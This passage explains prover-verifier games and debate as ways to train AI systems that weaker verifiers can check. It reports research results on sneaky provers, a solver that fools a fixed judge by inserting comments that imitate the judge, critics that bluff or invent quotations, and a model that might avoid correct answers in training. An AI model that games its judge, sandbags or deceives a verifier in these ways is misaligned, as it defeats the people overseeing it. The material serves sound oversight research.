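The forecasting models had more to gain from training than the prover in the counting illustration. Training with the Brier rule reduced GPT-OSS-120B's squared error by about 0.02 per question, which is about 200 times the gap between honest counting and always answering 0.5. The models could also improve gradually by making better use of the news, without first mastering an exact computation.

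In one respect, a model would be easier to train on counting than on forecasting. In a rational proof, the verifier can draw a new random input each time the prover reports on the same formula, so memorising earlier results would not reveal the next one. A forecast event happens only once, so a model that sees the same question again can learn its outcome. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiment used each question only once because repeated questions led to severe overfitting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also warns that rewards based on a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely justifies what happened.

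## Provers trained against verifiers and opponents that also learn

A rational proof becomes a game again if the developer trains the verifier along with the prover, because the prover's best message and the verifier's best rule for accepting messages then each depend on what the other agent currently does. Adding a second prover that argues against the first also makes it a game.

Developers accept this complication because a scoring rule needs some event that reveals the truth at least on average, such as a random test of a formula. Many tasks, such as reviewing a large change to a program, have no such event. A trained verifier could learn what good evidence looks like, and a rival prover could point out flaws that the verifier would otherwise miss.

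### Who commits first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied yes-or-no questions. The verifier's reward rises with the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's reward rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes", regardless of the correct answer. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no. A verifier is reliable if some prover can convince it that the answer is yes whenever that is true, and no prover can when it is false.

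Whether an equilibrium has a reliable verifier depends on who chooses a strategy first and on when the question appears. Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders of these events, which fall into four groups.

| Order | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits to a rule before the question appears, and the prover replies | Always reliable |
| Both choose at once, then the question appears | Some are reliable; in others the verifier ignores the prover |
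| The prover commits, the verifier replies, then the question appears | Can be useless, because the prover sends no information |
| The verifier sees the question before choosing a rule | Can be useless, because the rule is just the answer to that question |

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first and the other plays a best reply. A prover that commits first does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the answer. Suppose yes and no are equally common. With such messages, the verifier gives each answer a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 per question. If the messages reveal the answer, the verifier becomes certain of "no" half the time, and the prover's loss has no limit.

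When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, the game has an uninformative equilibrium like the one in peer prediction. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover gains nothing by sending better ones, and if the messages contain no information, the verifier gains nothing by reading them.

### What gradient training reached

Anil and colleagues proved that learners can avoid this trap in a very simple game. The prover sees a 0 or a 1, where 1 means the answer is yes. It can send "1" only if it saw a 1, "0" only if it saw a 0, and a blank in either case, so a message of "1" proves that the answer is yes.

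Suppose the prover starts by sending a blank half the time, whatever it saw. A blank leaves the verifier 50% sure the answer is yes, while a "1" guarantees a yes. The prover learns to send "1" more often when it can, and to send blanks instead of "0". Once it sends blanks for 10% of ones and 90% of zeros, the answer behind a blank is yes only 10% of the time. This makes sending "1" even more valuable, so learning reinforces the reliable outcome. Under output agreement, by contrast, constant reports reinforced one another.

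The proof assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover and that every message starts with a positive probability. The second assumption is needed because a verifier that received only blanks would never learn what a "1" means. The order of moves matters here too. When the prover's updates took the verifier's future response into account, gradient descent led the prover to send only blanks.

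In a harder test, neural networks looked for a small plus sign in a 10 × 10 image. The prover always argued that the plus was blue, and the verifier could examine only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus or, if there wasn't one, of the patch most like it. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover, and also searched directly for messages that would fool the verifier. Almost no false claims succeeded, whereas a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim.

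These results are favourable because Anil and colleagues reported the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier did best. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The researchers also trained the prover to solve the task beforehand, partly to make its first messages informative enough that the verifier would not ignore them.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) also found that the equilibrium theorem is limited to provers that never randomise. If provers can randomise, then for some problems an equilibrium with the verifier moving first can be unreliable, and a reliable protocol need not be an equilibrium. Their own protocol lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds. In theory, this extends what the verifier can check from NP to PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory,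 though possibly over a very long time.

Hammond and Adam-Day also distinguish a verifier's average error from its worst case. A verifier that accepts one kind of faulty program may have a low average error on today's programs. But a prover that learns to write that kind of program can fool it every time.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models and grade-school maths problems. In their main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round had two stages:

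1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an answer key and solutions from provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, but the verifier's training data now include the latest tricks.

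The reward compares a solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. When a solution scores 0.8 above average, the helpful prover earns 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. A solution that scores below average earns −1 whether or not it is correct. Being correct therefore raises the helpful prover's reward only when its solution convinces the verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always put correctness first in the helpful role and incorrectness first in the sneaky role. This reward fitted their equilibrium theorem better but worked worse. The two roles quickly developed different styles, so a verifier could score solutions by style without checking the maths. A small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training with this reward, but could hardly do so in the last round with the other reward.

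The helpful prover solved more problems from round to round, though fewer than a prover trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions by collecting almost 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging the correctness-only prover as it improved, but faster and more accurate with later versions of the helpful prover. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which solved substantially fewer problems.

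The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with new provers that played only the sneaky role or simply maximised the verifier's score. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. The smaller verifier from the main experiment remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round. Longer or different attacks might still work, so these tests don't show that either verifier is reliable.

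Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the two had equal compute, the verifier did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

The method requires an answer key, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Debate is meant for cases where the developer doesn't have one.

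### Debate before a fixed judge

In debate, two models argue before a judge, and one wins what the other loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 and proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing power can correctly settle any problem in PSPACE. The debaters split a long argument into smaller and smaller parts until they disagree about a step that the judge can check. Unlike peer graders, they can't both gain by coordinating on an uninformative outcome, because their payoffs are opposed.

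The theorem doesn't cover debaters that are still learning, or a judge they can mislead. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters, after an earlier attempt had produced no significant improvement. But the 2024 experiment assigned debaters to defend wrong answers half the time, so it couldn't show whether a debater would choose to be truthful.

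Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its own answer. They trained one Gemini model both to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker, fixed Gemini model judged eight times whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Except in a comparison run, they used the answer key only to measure the results.

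| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward rose |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge never changed.

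Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns 0.50 more reward on average than a wrong one. If the solver finds phrases that get 85% of wrong answers accepted, the difference falls to 0.05. As in the second-price auction, the incentive to be truthful shrinks as learning proceeds. A critic can preserve that incentive by exposing wrong answers more often than it discredits correct ones.

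The solver's tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while the maths differs. In majority-vote training, too, errors in the same direction on many questions did the most harm.

The gain in peak accuracy was only about two percentage points, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. Each step of debate training changed the solver less than a step of ordinary training, because the learning rate was a quarter as high and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the apparent resistance to exploitation may therefore be due to slower learning.

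*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined when a critic helps a judge without any training. On programming problems and visual puzzles, critiques improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model and task pairings and made no improvement in the other two. They helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

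### A critic that never concedes

Debate rewards the solver for being truthful, but not necessarily the critic. The critic gets no reward when the judge accepts a correct solution, so it gains by attacking every solution. Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, whatever its instructions.

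The critic needed a word limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote much longer texts and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. If the critic always wins, the solver earns the same reward for correct and wrong answers, and the outcome is uninformative. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

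A solver can still improve when its judge is exploited. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which the solver's accuracy rose even though a critic misled the judge with spurious objections. Correct answers only need to receive more reward than wrong ones, even if the judge rejects both too often.

When the judge could not reason privately or write more than 50 words, the critic bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and accuracy then nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the standard judge. However, the solver also resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

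Kenton and colleagues tested whether play had settled by matching solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Neither side clearly improved after about 40% of the training, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. But play can settle without reaching an equilibrium, as it did among the Q-learning sellers. In a separate experiment, the critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when rewarded directly for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the true verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to sway to provide a clear learning signal.

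Researchers disagree about how much the critic needs to learn. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. They also cite an experiment that simulated training by selecting the best of several attempts, and optimising the critic added little there.

### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false. An honest opponent may know that there is a flaw without being able to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol to deal with this:

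1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim in the same way, until a person can judge what remains.

The prover has to identify an error in the estimator's probabilities, so the estimator wins if neither side can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can win against it on average.

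The solution concept is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover commits first. That order led to silence in the game studied by Anil and colleagues, but here a prover can't win by staying silent. The prover must commit first because the proof constructs the estimator by playing the prover against itself many times, which requires a fixed prover. If training updates both, the prover keeps changing after the estimator responds to it.

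The honest prover also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Suppose an argument has 20 independent steps and fails if any step is wrong. If each step is 99% likely to be right, the conclusion is 82% likely, but at 95% per step it is 36% likely. If any 15 correct steps are enough, the conclusion is more than 99.9% likely in both cases. An estimator can defeat the argument that needs all 20 steps by slightly lowering every probability, even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

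Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a protocol successful if the prover answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. They expect debate training to favour stable arguments because unstable ones lose on average. This reasoning is based on incentives and does not establish whether learners follow them.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such a prover and estimator, using small Llama models and questions about long texts. They trained the estimator on the Brier rule every step and the prover with GRPO every fifth step. A stronger model provided the correct labels for the subclaims. After 100 steps, the estimator's accuracy still fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's reward was mostly negative. Larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did little better.

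Guan and Hou's measurements show that the prover hardly moved from its starting point, so it probably didn't learn enough to reach any equilibrium. They describe the result instead as a collapse into uninformative equilibria. The prover's subclaims were often unrelated to the original claim, and the labels were noisy. In a sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, much like a prover that avoids counting by always answering 0.5. The experiment shows how hard the protocol is to learn with small models and little computing power, but it barely tests the theorem.

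### What a safety argument needs from training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for systems trained through debate and concludes that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Guan and Hou note that the paper proposes fine-tuning a language model through a debate process that meets the theoretical requirements, but doesn't test such a process.

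An equilibrium theorem can support such a case only if training brings the models close to the equilibrium it describes. A stable reward is weak evidence of this. Freezing one side and training the other hard against it, as Anil and colleagues did with their verifier, would give better evidence, though the training could still miss a profitable strategy.

Exploration is therefore as important as convergence. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak. A model that had learned never to give correct answers, or that deliberately avoided them during training, would be harder to correct.

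The training methods differ in how play could become uninformative, when truth pays more and what the players learn about answers they didn't try.

| Training | Route to an uninformative outcome | When truth pays strictly more | Feedback on untried answers | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | The verifier ignores the prover | For the prover, when the answer is yes and the verifier accepts proofs | Yes, through gradients | None |
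| Kirchner and colleagues | The verifier learns styles instead of maths | For a helpful solution that scores above average | For the verifier only | Helpful and sneaky provers |
| Kenton and colleagues | One side wins every debate | For the solver, while the judge is more likely to accept correct answers | No | Solver and critic |
| Guan and Hou | The estimator always answers 50% | For the estimator, if the labels are accurate | For the estimator only | None |

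In Anil and colleagues' experiments, the prover could calculate how changing its message would affect the verifier's answer, but language-model provers learn only from the solutions they write. Kenton and colleagues sampled several responses at the same point in a debate, which let the model compare them under similar conditions, but these samples don't show what a completely different response would have earned. Like the Q-learning bidders, these provers can therefore miss a better strategy that they rarely or never try.

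Sharing a model between players is less dangerous in debate than in majority-vote training, where one update can raise every attempt's reward. In debate, the solver's and critic's rewards from the judge always add up to 1, so no update can raise both. But the two roles can still interfere with each other's learning. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why their helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, as the sneaky role improved. Kenton and colleagues point out that separate models, which would avoid this interference, would need twice as much memory.
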